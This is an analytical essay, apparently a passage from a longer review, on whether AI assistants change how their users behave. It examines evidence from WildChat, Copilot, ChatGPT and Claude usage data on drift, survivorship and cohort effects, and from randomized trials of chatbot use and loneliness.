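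When one person has several addresses, a long-standing user can look like one person who left and another who arrived. In the invented example above, suppose 200 of the 600 stayers get new addresses during the year. The logs now show 400 stayers, 600 leavers and 1,100 newcomers. If the 200 are typical stayers, the split of 4, 1 and 9 points stays the same, because the average for the remaining stayers is unchanged. But personal use among the apparent newcomers is now 47% instead of 50%, because they include old users. A heavy user who appears as several light ones also makes the difference between heavy and light users look smaller, which may be partly why Hicke and Tomlinson found a much weaker difference in WildChat.

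When people share an address, it can look as if a single user has changed. If one housemate uses the assistant for coursework and another later starts asking it for advice about a breakup, their address will seem to belong to a student who has grown more emotional. Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This filter removed only 3,099 addresses but about a fifth of all conversations. It was a sensible way to exclude shared networks, but it may also have excluded some of the heaviest individual users, who matter most in a study of sustained use.

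### How quickly habits form

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) used WildChat to study how people phrase requests. They took sessions from April 2023 to May 2024 whose opening message asks for a task, and separated the task from the wording around it. In "please write a poem", writing a poem is the task and "please" is part of the wording. They kept 7,955 addresses with more than three sessions each, 139,535 sessions in total. For most of the analysis, they used the 2,032 addresses whose activity spanned at least 15 days and ten sessions.

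Users kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped trying new ways to word their requests. Zhu and colleagues' fitted curves imply that after 20 sessions an average user has tried about 14 kinds of task but only three or four kinds of wording. Most of the variety in wording appears within the first five sessions. Users did not converge on a common style, so they seem to settle into personal habits rather than discover one best way to prompt.

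A flattening curve does not by itself prove that habits form. Someone who always chose at random among three ways of asking would also produce new wordings quickly at first and then run out. Zhu and colleagues have better evidence. They found that neighbouring sessions became more similar as users gained experience, and that this rise almost disappeared when they shuffled the order of each person's sessions. The shuffled data contain the same people at every point, so the departure of users with more varied wording can't explain the difference, and wording does become more repetitive over time.

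Zhu and colleagues also argue that early wording shapes later wording. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. But polite people would say "please" both early and late even if the first five sessions had no influence on them. The researchers tried to remove such differences with a statistical model that gives each person their own baseline tendency, and the association remained very strong. However, early use is also fixed for each person, so the model cannot properly distinguish a habit formed with the chatbot from one brought to it. The researchers state that their data cannot support causal conclusions.

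The study also linked early variety to how long people stayed, using a survival model. Such a model analyses the time until an event, in this case a person's last use, and can include people who are still active when the data end by recording only that they lasted at least that long. Zhu and colleagues used a version in which each factor stretches or shrinks the remaining time:

$$\log T_u=\beta_0+\beta_1\bar d_u+\sigma\varepsilon_u$$

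Here $T_u$ is how many more days person $u$ keeps using the chatbot, and $\bar d_u$ is the average difference in wording between their first few sessions, where 0 means identical. The last term is random variation, scaled by $\sigma$. With the first four sessions as the early period, $\beta_1$ was 5.45. A person whose $\bar d_u$ was 0.01 higher would be expected to keep using the chatbot $e^{0.0545}$ times as long, or 5.6% longer. For a difference of 0.1, the expected increase is 72.5%. Using the first three or five sessions gave similar results.

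The finding doesn't show that prompting people to vary their wording would keep them using the chatbot, since someone with many uses for it will probably both vary their requests and stay. And because a user whose IP address changes looks like one who left, the model may partly be predicting who has a stable internet connection. The finding is still useful for studying drift. It shows that people who stay already differ in their first few sessions from those who leave, and a comparison of long-term users with new ones will pick up that difference even if nobody learns anything.

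The study's comparison of two models bears directly on whether an assistant's behaviour changes its users. WildChat offered GPT-3.5 from the start and added the more capable GPT-4 about six months later, and 246 people had more than three sessions with each. Each person's last few GPT-3.5 sessions were usually worded almost alike, but their first GPT-4 sessions differed in wording from those by about as much as a new user's early sessions differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as renewed exploration, which suggests that habits can loosen when the model changes.

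However, the comparison is biased towards that result because it sets differences within one short period against differences between two periods, which tend to be larger if wording drifts at all. People also chose when to switch, perhaps because they had a new kind of task. A fairer test would compare them with people who stayed on GPT-3.5 over an equally long gap.

### Claude users by tenure

Companies can compare users of different tenure without tracking anyone over time. Anthropic (2026) did this in its March *Economic Index* report, using a sample of conversations from 5 to 12 February. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier used Claude more for work than newer users did, and brought it tasks that tend to require more education. People who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users.

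High-tenure users were also about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude from the transcript. Because some tasks are easier than others, the team compared people within the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, and the gap fell to about 3 points. After further adjustments for model, type of use and country, it was about 4. Everyone was using Claude in the same week, so model changes over time cannot explain the gap, although they could in a study that followed people for months.

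The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* presents the gap as showing that good results come with practice. Anthropic is more careful, saying the results are consistent with learning but could also come from differences between early and late adopters, or from survivorship, meaning that people who got poor results had already left.

If **learning** were the reason, the same person's success rate should rise with experience, but we can't tell from a one-week sample whether it did. The closest evidence is from Copilot, where completion rose by only 0–2% within users and heavy users differed from the start. That counts against a large learning effect, but not decisively, because Copilot was a different product studied two years earlier, the completion measure was poor, and some of Anthropic's users had been practising for much longer than six months.

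**Different early adopters** certainly explain part of the difference between high- and low-tenure users. The requests from users with the highest average tenure included AI research and startup fundraising, while those from users with the lowest included haikus and party food. According to the Anthropic report, the company's Super Bowl advertisements brought in many first-time users during the sample week, so the low-tenure group contained an unusual number of people who were just trying Claude out. Adjusting for task removes only the differences that the task categories capture. A professional programmer and a beginner may both ask for help with the same kind of bug, but the professional will describe it better on their first day with Claude. Claude may also judge a well-written conversation more favourably even when the result is the same.

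Survivorship alone could produce the whole adjusted gap. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 75% of their conversations and half in 55%, for an average of 65%. Over six months, 70% of the first group stay and only 30% of the second. The remaining users now average 69%, a gain of 4 points, though nobody has improved. These retention rates are invented, but a gap that size between satisfied and dissatisfied customers is plausible. The sample contains nobody who had signed up and then stopped using Claude, so Anthropic could not check for this effect.

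Anthropic argues that its adjustments rule out simple versions of these alternatives, such as long-time users bringing easier tasks. That is fair, but the adjustments don't rule out unmeasured skill or survivorship. A mixture of learning, unmeasured skill and survivorship seems most likely, with learning probably accounting for only part of the headline gap. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) did not separate them either. One of its analyses used tenure as a proxy for enthusiasm, because tenure distinguishes early from late adopters. If tenure reflects what kind of person a user is, it isn't a clean measure of how much that user has learned.

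### Correcting for people who leave

Researchers who have records of the people who left can try to correct for their absence by weighting the people who stayed. *Attention‐deficit hyperactivity disorder symptoms and brain morphology*, a health study that lost participants over time, describes the method. Researchers estimate each person's probability of staying from facts recorded at the start that relate to both staying and the outcome. They then weight each person who remains by the inverse of that probability, so someone with a 25% chance of staying counts as four people.

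In the invented example, the 1,000 original users might consist of 500 work-focused people, with 18% personal use, and 500 others, with 42%. Say 200 of the work-focused people stay and their personal use rises by 5 points, while 400 of the others stay and theirs falls by 1 point. The simple average over the 600 stayers is the same 1-point rise as before. Counting each work-focused stayer as 2.5 people and each of the others as 1.25 restores the original 500-to-500 balance and gives an estimated rise of 2 points for everyone who started.

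The weighted estimate is right only if the work-focused people who left would have changed like those who stayed. But they may have left because they had no interest in using the assistant for anything personal, and would not have changed at all. In that case, if the other people who left would have changed like the other people who stayed, the true figure is a rise of 0.5 points, and weighting has moved the estimate further from it, from 1 point to 2.

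Researchers cannot tell which of these cases holds from data on the users who stayed. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* lists the conditions for weighting to work: researchers must have measured everything relevant that predicts leaving, their model of who leaves must be correct, and the people who stay must include some who resemble those who left. Metten, Costet and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse probability weighting to handle attrition in cohort studies*, compared weighting with analysing only the people who remain, using nine simulated patterns of dropout. In six of the nine, the recorded data could not account for who was missing. They urge caution in using weighting. The recorded data seem likely to fall short for AI assistants too, because users may leave out of annoyance that has built up with the assistant or out of worry about how much they have come to rely on it.

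Survival models address the narrower question of how long people keep using an assistant and which early behaviour is associated with staying. They account for people who were still using it when the data ended. They can't show how the requests or tastes of people who left would have changed had they stayed. They also need a definition of leaving, which is hard to choose for a product that someone might ignore for two months and then use every day.

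Weighting also needs information about the people who left. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* notes that this is often unavailable, and Anthropic's one-week sample has none. A company could do better by recording the success rate of everyone who signed up in a given month during their first few weeks, before most of them leave. If the people still using the assistant six months later were already 4 points ahead in those first weeks, survivorship would explain the gap. If they started level with the people who left but later did better than users who had just joined, on the same tasks and with the same model, the case for learning would be much stronger.

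## Explaining shifts in what people use assistants for

On ChatGPT's consumer plans, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in one year. A pleasant assistant could cause such a shift by drawing people into new habits, but so could new users, new features or people moving their work to other products. Published totals can rule out some of these explanations, but rarely all but one.

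### The rise in non-work messages on ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) reported the rise in a working paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, randomly sampled messages from about 1.1 million conversations that people on the Free, Plus and Pro plans held between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model labelled each message. It was given up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context, but no information about the user's job. The labels covered whether the message was for paid work, its topic, and whether the user wanted information or advice, wanted something done, or was just expressing something.

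| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4-fold |
| Non-work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0-fold |
| All | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8-fold |

Work messages more than tripled even as their share fell, so the smaller share doesn't mean that people gave up using ChatGPT for work. Non-work messages include homework, recipes and shopping, so their rise doesn't show that people began confiding in ChatGPT. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of all messages, while relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9%.

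School terms are unlikely to explain the rise, because both measurements come from June. A change of method can't have produced it either, because the researchers used one labelling procedure for the whole period. The classifier could still have mislabelled some conversations if users began giving less context, for example by no longer mentioning that an email was for a client, but that would hardly account for 20 points.

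The restriction to consumer plans is a bigger problem. If an employer buys a company subscription, its staff may move their work there and keep their personal accounts for everything else. The non-work share on those accounts then rises even though nobody's habits have changed. Programmers may likewise have moved to specialized coding tools, which would fit the fall in technical help from 18% of work messages in July 2024 to just over 10% a year later. But to keep work's share at 47% in June 2025, consumer accounts would have needed about 1.7 billion work messages a day, roughly a billion more than they had. It seems unlikely that so many had moved elsewhere, so migration probably explains only part of the shift.

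### New arrivals or existing users

The user base was changing too. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, counting only users whose names could be classified. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

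These groups use ChatGPT differently, but the measured differences are too small to explain the whole 20-point fall in the share of messages that were for work. Among users whose education the researchers could match, 48% of messages from people with some graduate education were for work, compared with 37% from people without a bachelor's degree. Even if every user had belonged to the first group in 2024 and the second in 2025, the work share would have fallen by only 11 points. Replacing users in computing jobs with users in non-professional jobs would have lowered it by 17 points, and neither replacement actually happened on that scale. Age could matter more, since only about 23% of messages from users under 26 were for work, but the user base would have had to become much younger within a year.

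To test the role of newcomers more directly, Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they had signed up. Later cohorts had a slightly higher non-work share than earlier ones, but the share also rose within existing cohorts, and the paper attributes the overall shift primarily to this rise. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author, attributes more than two thirds of the growth to changes within cohorts. In his view, people send relatively more non-work messages the longer they stay, and new users are not especially keen on personal use.

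The data support the first half of that reading better than the second. Cohorts with two years' experience of ChatGPT had a slightly lower non-work share than those that had just joined. If long experience made people use it for personal matters, their share should have been clearly higher. Unless newcomers differed from earlier users by just enough to hide an effect of tenure, something was changing use in all the cohorts in the same months, perhaps a new feature, a better model or a wider change in what people think chatbots are for.

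The timing of growth in total use is also open to interpretation. An economist's blog post, *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), links a jump within cohorts around March and April 2025 to OpenAI's o3 model. But OpenAI added a very popular image generator to ChatGPT in late March and didn't release o3 until three weeks later, in mid-April, so monthly totals can't separate the effects of the two releases.

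### Why change within a cohort is not change within a person

No one joins a sign-up cohort after it is formed, but its average can still change when people leave or when some increase their use more than others, just as it can for a whole user base. Suppose a cohort has 100 people who each send 10 messages a day. Half use ChatGPT mainly for work, and 20% of their messages are non-work. For the other half, 86% are non-work. Across the cohort, 53% of messages are therefore non-work.

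Over the next year, 20 of the work-focused people leave. The other 30 carry on as before, while the 50 people who prefer personal use now send 24 messages a day. The cohort's non-work share rises to 73%, the same increase as ChatGPT's, although no individual's mix of messages has changed.

Real cohorts are probably not divided so neatly, but people do leave, and use grew within every ChatGPT cohort. OpenAI attributes this growth to better models and to people discovering new uses for them. But average use per active member also rises if light users quit, even if nobody discovers a new use.

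Hicke and Tomlinson avoided this problem in their Copilot study by comparing each person's early and late use. They found that newcomers drove most of the population trend. They also gave each of a person's active days equal weight, so someone who began sending five times as many messages did not count for five times as much. This may be one reason their result looks so different from OpenAI's. They also studied a different product, for half as long, and measured the type of task instead of whether it was for work. The two findings are compatible, because use within ChatGPT's cohorts could have changed a lot overall while the typical member's use changed very little.

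OpenAI could find out whether people's habits changed by making the same per-person comparison for accounts active in both June 2024 and June 2025. An average rise near 20 points would mean that habits had changed. If the rise were only 3 points, most of the shift would have to come from turnover and from heavier use by people who already preferred personal topics.

### Workplace assistants

In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied use that the consumer sample leaves out, following organizations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that employers buy and manage, between January 2024 and March 2026. They measured use partly in output tokens, the fragments of words that a model writes. Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organizations that had adopted by June 2025. These earlier adopters therefore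 accounted for about half of the growth, since their output rose by three times the June total and overall output rose by six times that total.

Cohorts are more informative here, because use accelerated in all of them at once in early 2026, whether organizations had just adopted ChatGPT or had used it for two years. The researchers reasonably infer a cause that affected customers broadly, rather than the normal growth that follows adoption. The pattern doesn't identify that cause, since a better model, a new feature and a wave of enthusiasm among managers would all produce it.

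Output can also grow without more requests. If a new model writes answers twice as long, output doubles even if employees ask the same things as before. Average use can rise when an organization gives accounts to more staff. Early-career workers and trainees sent roughly eight to nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same organization, so extending access to them would raise the average even if everyone's habits stayed the same.

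The study cannot show whether employees' tasks changed. Its task classifier has labels only from 30 October 2025, and the researchers report the mix of tasks only once, six months after each organization adopted the product.

Microsoft has published data on how the tasks people bring to its own workplace assistant, M365 Copilot Chat, changed between June and September 2025. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled about 310,000 conversations a week and used a language model to label one randomly chosen prompt from each. The share of prompts seeking information fell by 5%. They tentatively interpret this as a move away from using chat as a search engine, but add that other uses may have grown faster. The data also cover only one summer, so the decline could be seasonal rather than lasting.

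### Topic rankings in consumer Copilot

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's consumer assistant from January to September 2025. Programming was much more common in January than in September, while society, culture and history moved up. The researchers suggest that existing users broadened their habits and less technical people joined, but they did not measure how much either contributed.

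They also ranked topics instead of reporting each one's share of conversations, which makes the size of any change hard to judge. A topic that grows from 6% to 7% can still drop two places if two others overtake it, and another can gain a place only because the one above it shrank sharply.

A change of device could produce a similar shift. Health was the top topic on phones at every hour of the day, while technology and work dominated on computers. Suppose health makes up 15% of phone conversations and 5% of computer conversations. If phones go from a third of all use to two thirds, health rises from 8.3% to 11.7% overall, even though its share on each device stays the same. The researchers split many of their analyses by device, which guards against this error, but their main comparison of January with September combines the two.

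Some of the shifts have recognizable outside causes. Use for language learning and science declined in the summer, as one would expect from school holidays. On computers, requests to create art reached third and fourth place for two months and then left the top ten. The researchers connect this with public excitement about image generation. A study comparing the month before the craze with its peak would have found a large change in users' interests, but most of that change soon disappeared.

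### Shifts in Claude's task mix

Anthropic's *Economic Index* reports that personal use of Claude.ai, the company's chat product, rose from 35% of conversations in a week of November 2025 to 42% in a week of February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, so work stayed at about 46%. The share of conversations involving the ten most common tasks, from a US government list of job tasks, fell from 24% to 19%.

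The share of personal use could have risen without any increase in the number of personal conversations. Out of every 100 conversations in November, 35 were personal, 19 were coursework and 46 were work. Removing 9 coursework and 8 work conversations leaves 83, and the same 35 personal ones make up 42% of them. Coursework is then 12% and work 46%, as in February. Claude was attracting new users at the time, so totals need not have fallen. The same shares would appear if personal use had grown faster than the rest.

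Anthropic gives plausible reasons for both subtractions. Students in some countries were on winter break during the February sample. Programmers were also moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, a coding tool. The Index counts Claude Code traffic under Anthropic's API, the interface through which software uses Claude. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in API traffic.

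Adding the two products together would not fix the comparison, because Claude Code breaks a job into many small requests and the Index labels each one as a separate task. A programmer who moves one long conversation to Claude Code could therefore drop out of one series and add dozens of records to the other.

Anthropic also points to casual users who began signing up in larger numbers around February, but they probably played a smaller part. The share of personal use was only 6 points higher among the newest users than among those who had joined a year earlier, so even replacing all the year-old accounts with new ones would not produce the full 7-point rise.

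The next edition, from June 2026, is hard to compare with either of these because Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and added Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude carries out with less supervision. In the combined chat and Cowork data, personal use was about 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If traffic were equal every day, the weekly average would be about 39%, below February's 42%. Adding a work-oriented product could lower the average by itself, so the drop doesn't show that people had returned to using Claude for work.

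Continuous sampling makes short-lived events easier to spot. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. A seven-day sample from that week would have overstated how much people usually use Claude for tax help. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still listed 26 June as its last update, so there was no later edition with the same method to compare with the June one.

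### Rival causes and the patterns they leave

Most explanations predict whether use in a category should rise or fall, when the change should start, who should show it and whether it should last. The table lists these predictions, along with complications that could mislead an analyst.

| Possible cause | Pattern to look for | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | A jump at launch in the tasks it serves, across all cohorts that have access | Curiosity can produce a spike that fades within weeks |
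| Better model | A lasting rise in tasks the model newly does well, absent among people still on the old model | Companies often release features at the same time, and keen users switch first |
| Price or usage limits | A change on the affected plan, especially among people who used to hit the limit | A cheaper plan also attracts different users |
| School terms | Falls and recoveries on dates that differ by country, mostly among students | A comparison of different months can mistake a holiday for a trend |
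| Publicity | A burst of sign-ups, with little change among existing users | News can also remind existing users to try something new |
| Assistant's tone | A change among people who get the new tone and not among similar people who don't, probably growing with exposure | A model update usually changes tone and ability together |
| Work moving to another product | A fall in one product and a rise in another for the same people | The two products may count a task differently |
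| New way of counting | A break on the date the method changed, which disappears when analysts relabel old data | Companies may no longer have the old conversations |

Several causes can act at once, and some lead to others. A feature may attract publicity, which brings newcomers who use the assistant for different things. The patterns are most useful for ruling out explanations. For example, if existing users changed as much as the whole user base did, a burst of sign-ups can't be the main reason.

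The effects of a change in an assistant's tone are especially hard to recognize because they aren't tied to one category of request. Adding an image generator should increase requests for images, but a warmer tone might lead people to ask for more advice, have longer conversations about everything, or return more often with the same requests. An analyst who searches enough categories after an update will find one that rose, so analysts need to predict which kind of use will increase before they look at the data.

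### Which data could isolate the assistant's behaviour

None of these aggregate series can separate the effect of the assistant's behaviour from other causes. Users received whatever the company had released, and tone, ability, features and the user base all changed together.

A staged release comes closer, because some people get a new version before others. An analyst can compare how much each group changed:

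$$\text{effect}=(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-(B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}})$$

Here $A$ is the average non-work share among people who got the new version, and $B$ is the average among those who kept the old one. If the share rises from 50% to 58% in the first group and from 50% to 55% in the second, the estimated effect is 3 points. The 5-point rise common to both groups could come from holidays, publicity or anything else that affected everyone.

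The calculation is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new version. This is doubtful when users choose the new version themselves, or when a company offers it to paying customers first. Random assignment makes the assumption credible, and companies already use it when they test candidate models. The analyst also has to keep counting people who stop using the assistant. Otherwise, a version that drives away people who use it mainly for work would seem to shift users toward personal use.

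Even a randomized test of a new model estimates only the combined effect of everything that changed. If the model is both warmer and better at medical questions, a rise in health conversations could come from either change. To isolate the effect of warmth, researchers would need to compare two equally capable versions that differ in tone, with people using them long enough to form habits.

Afterwards the company could give both groups the same version. If their requests immediately became alike, people had been responding to the replies they were getting at the time. A difference that persisted would be much better evidence that the assistant had changed its users.

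Outside researchers can't run such a test on a company's product without the company's help. In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, three research groups designed their own studies of Claude use, and the company collected aggregate data for them. This arrangement lets outsiders ask questions a company might not have asked. To study causes, though, they would also need the company to vary what users receive, or to share results from tests of this kind that it has already run.

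## Testing effects on loneliness and dependence with month-long trials

OpenAI's logs of heavy voice users could not show whether ChatGPT had made anyone lonelier or more dependent on it, because lonely people may talk to it more. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions at random. If the groups are large and few people drop out, they start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the assigned condition or from chance.

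The main trials of loneliness and dependence assigned participants to quite different conditions, and each can test only the effects of what it assigned. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave everyone ChatGPT and varied its mode and the topic of conversation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) asked some people to discuss their feelings with an assistant every day and others to use AI as usual. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited regular ChatGPT users and had half of them give up AI for two weeks.

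### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial

Fang and colleagues, of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, recruited adults in the United States through an online platform and paid them $100 to complete the study. Participants had to talk with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. About half already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, but 70% had never used its voice mode.

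Each person was randomly assigned one of three modes: ordinary text, a neutral voice instructed to be formal and composed, or an engaging voice instructed to express feelings and reflect the user's emotions. Each was also randomly assigned one of three conversation types: any topic they chose, a daily personal prompt (such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for), or a daily non-personal prompt (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). The combinations made nine groups.

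The prompts changed the conversations. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the personal group, 10% in the open-ended group and almost none in the non-personal group. The paper also examines whether these participants would choose a person or an AI for support.

The trial had four main outcomes, each an average of answers to a short questionnaire:

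- **Loneliness**, from 1 to 4, with eight items such as how often the person feels left out.
- **Socializing**, from 0 to 5, with six questions about how many relatives and friends the person sees, confides in or could ask for help.
- **Emotional dependence**, from 1 to 5, with five statements such as always needing the chatbot to be available.
- **Problematic use**, from 1 to 5, with eleven statements about things like losing sleep over the chatbot or failing to cut down.

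Participants used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day on average, barely more than the minimum. That is about two and a half hours over the month, so the trial tested light use. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day.

### Voice, text and topic

The main analysis predicted each person's score at the end of week four from their mode, conversation type, daily use, age, gender and starting score. The table gives the resulting differences in scale points. A minus sign means less loneliness, socializing, dependence or problematic use.

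| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Socializing (0–5) | Dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | +0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Non-personal instead of open-ended topics | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
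| One standard deviation more daily use (not randomized) | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.11 | +0.04 |

These effects are very small. If someone changes one of their eight loneliness answers by one step, say from "sometimes" to "often", their score moves by 0.125 points. The 0.04-point difference between the neutral voice and text is about a third of that. Even the largest voice effect, 0.11 points less dependence with the engaging voice, is just over half a step on one of the five dependence questions.

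The differences are probably also less certain than the paper suggests. Fang and colleagues report most of the voice differences as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. But their regression table lists 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which should equal the number of independent observations minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. With 981 people and nine estimated quantities, the figure should be 972. Counting each person five times gives exactly the printed figure (981 × 5 − 9 = 4,896).

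If that is what happened, the true margins of error are about √5, or 2.2, times as wide as reported. The differences in loneliness and all the differences between topics could then easily be due to chance. Only the engaging voice's lower dependence and lower problematic use would remain significant, the second barely. With 16 comparisons of mode and topic, we would expect about one significant result by chance.

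Another analysis in the paper, which accounts for repeated weekly scores from the same person, found no significant effect of mode or topic on any of the four outcomes. Because it averages over the month, including the starting survey, it could understate an effect that appeared only near the end. Still, the two analyses together give little reason to believe that voice made people less lonely than text did.

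### Why controlling for time spent causes trouble

All of these comparisons hold daily use constant, which is a problem because the assigned mode affected how long people used ChatGPT. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice.

If two people each used ChatGPT for eight minutes a day, one by text and one with the engaging voice, the text user is further above their group's average, and so may be unusually lonely or unusually fond of chatbots. Comparing people with equal use therefore brings back differences between the groups that random assignment had removed. It also excludes any effect the engaging voice has by getting people to talk for longer, which is one of the most obvious ways it could make them dependent.

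A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The published confidence intervals for daily use imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 minutes. Adding back the part of the dependence difference that goes with longer use gives

$$-0.114+0.106\times\frac{6.16-4.35}{2.6}\approx-0.04$$

People with the engaging voice probably ended the month about 0.04 points less dependent than people with text, on a five-point scale. The margin of error is roughly 0.09 points either way, so this is indistinguishable from no difference. The result is still evidence against a large average increase in dependence from the engaging voice, at least among people who finish such a trial and use ChatGPT for a few minutes a day.

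The effect on time spent is one of the trial's more useful findings. The text figure is doubtful, because the researchers estimated duration from the messages, which can miss time spent typing. But participants also used the engaging voice about 11% more than the neutral voice, and the same problem hardly affects that comparison. If this happened in a commercial product, people with the engaging version would supply more of the conversations the company collects, even if nobody's tastes had changed.

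Mode also affected what people said. Text users disclosed more about themselves than voice users, and automated classifiers flagged more emotional content in their messages. People with the engaging voice made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions. The trial didn't switch everyone to the same version afterwards, so it cannot show whether these differences would have lasted.

### People who used ChatGPT more

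The last row of the table, which has attracted the most attention, shows that people who used ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and had higher dependence and problematic use. These associations are also small, but they remain after the correction for counting each person five times.

These results are correlational, however, because Fang and colleagues randomly assigned modes and topics but let participants choose how far to exceed five minutes. As with the voice logs, an event such as a divorce could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. Adjusting for starting scores doesn't solve this, because that person may have been content when the trial began. People who socialized less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09, so at least part of the link probably exists because people's circumstances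 affect how much they use it.

The same caution applies to the claim that the benefits of voice faded with heavy use. Among people with the neutral voice, each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with a further 0.055-point fall in socializing compared with text. But participants were not randomly assigned to heavy use, so heavy users of this formal, distant voice may be unusual in ways that heavy users of text are not.

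Longer studies can have the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced human contact, but its participants had chosen to use their companions. To test the effect of usage time directly, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use an assistant for either five or thirty minutes a day. This design is simple but may be ethically awkward if they suspect that thirty minutes does harm.

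### Losing three fifths of the sample

The analysis includes 981 (39%) of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial. Some quit, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, filled in surveys late, used the wrong mode or, according to the paper, averaged fewer than ten messages per session.

Each of these rules depends on what people did after the trial assigned them a chatbot. If the chatbot influenced who got bored, uncomfortable or busy, the remaining groups may no longer be alike. The nine groups started with about 282 people each and finished with about 109, and none finished with fewer than 99. The similar dropout rates are reassuring, but people could still have left different groups for different reasons.

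A small difference in who drops out can produce effects of the size in the table. Suppose that half the people in each group are having a bad month, in which their loneliness rises by 0.4 points, and the other half are having a good month, in which it falls by 0.4. Neither version of the chatbot affects their loneliness. In the text group, 55 people having a bad month and 55 having a good month stay in the trial. In the voice group, people having a bad month are a bit less willing to talk aloud, so 50 of them stay, along with 60 people having a good month.

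| | Bad month (+0.4) | Good month (−0.4) | Average change among those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Voice | 50 | 60 | −0.04 |

Voice now appears to reduce loneliness by 0.04 points, the same amount as in the real trial. Adjusting for starting scores would not help, because people who had a good month and people who had a bad one may have started at the same level.

Researchers usually guard against bias from dropout by continuing to survey people who stop using the chatbot and counting them in their assigned group, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. Excluding these people limits the result to participants willing to do a daily task for a month, and probably leaves out many who disliked the chatbot.

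### What the starting measurements missed

Participants first answered the questions on dependence and problematic use after a week with their assigned chatbot, because the questions are about that chatbot. But if the engaging voice raised dependence by 0.3 points in the first week and dependence then stayed level, the higher score would count as those participants' baseline. The main analysis adjusts for that baseline, so it would find no effect. Comparing the groups' final scores without this adjustment would avoid the problem, because random assignment had made the groups alike before the first conversation.

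Scores after the first week were also close to the bottom of the scale, averaging 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use. Most participants had almost no dependence to reduce, and a shift in a few of them would barely change the average.

Fang and colleagues did measure loneliness and socializing before the trial. Across all nine groups, both fell by about 0.02 points a week, or 0.08 over the month. These declines don't show that ChatGPT eased loneliness or reduced socializing, because every group had a chatbot and, as they point out, holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

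*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app called Flourish among students at several institutions. Loneliness fell over the semester even in the group without the app, plausibly because students were settling in. It fell faster in the group with the app, and only the difference between the groups can be credited to the app.

### Companion chatbots against word games

Guingrich and Graziano criticize the 981-person trial for lacking a comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, and note that its coefficients are small. In their own trial at Princeton University, they asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing online word games such as Wordle. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and both groups averaged 6.6 days a week. The analysis includes the 155 who finished, 78 with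 Replika and 77 with word games.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in a broader measure of social health, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. People talking to Replika reported more desire for company and support than the other group after one week (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

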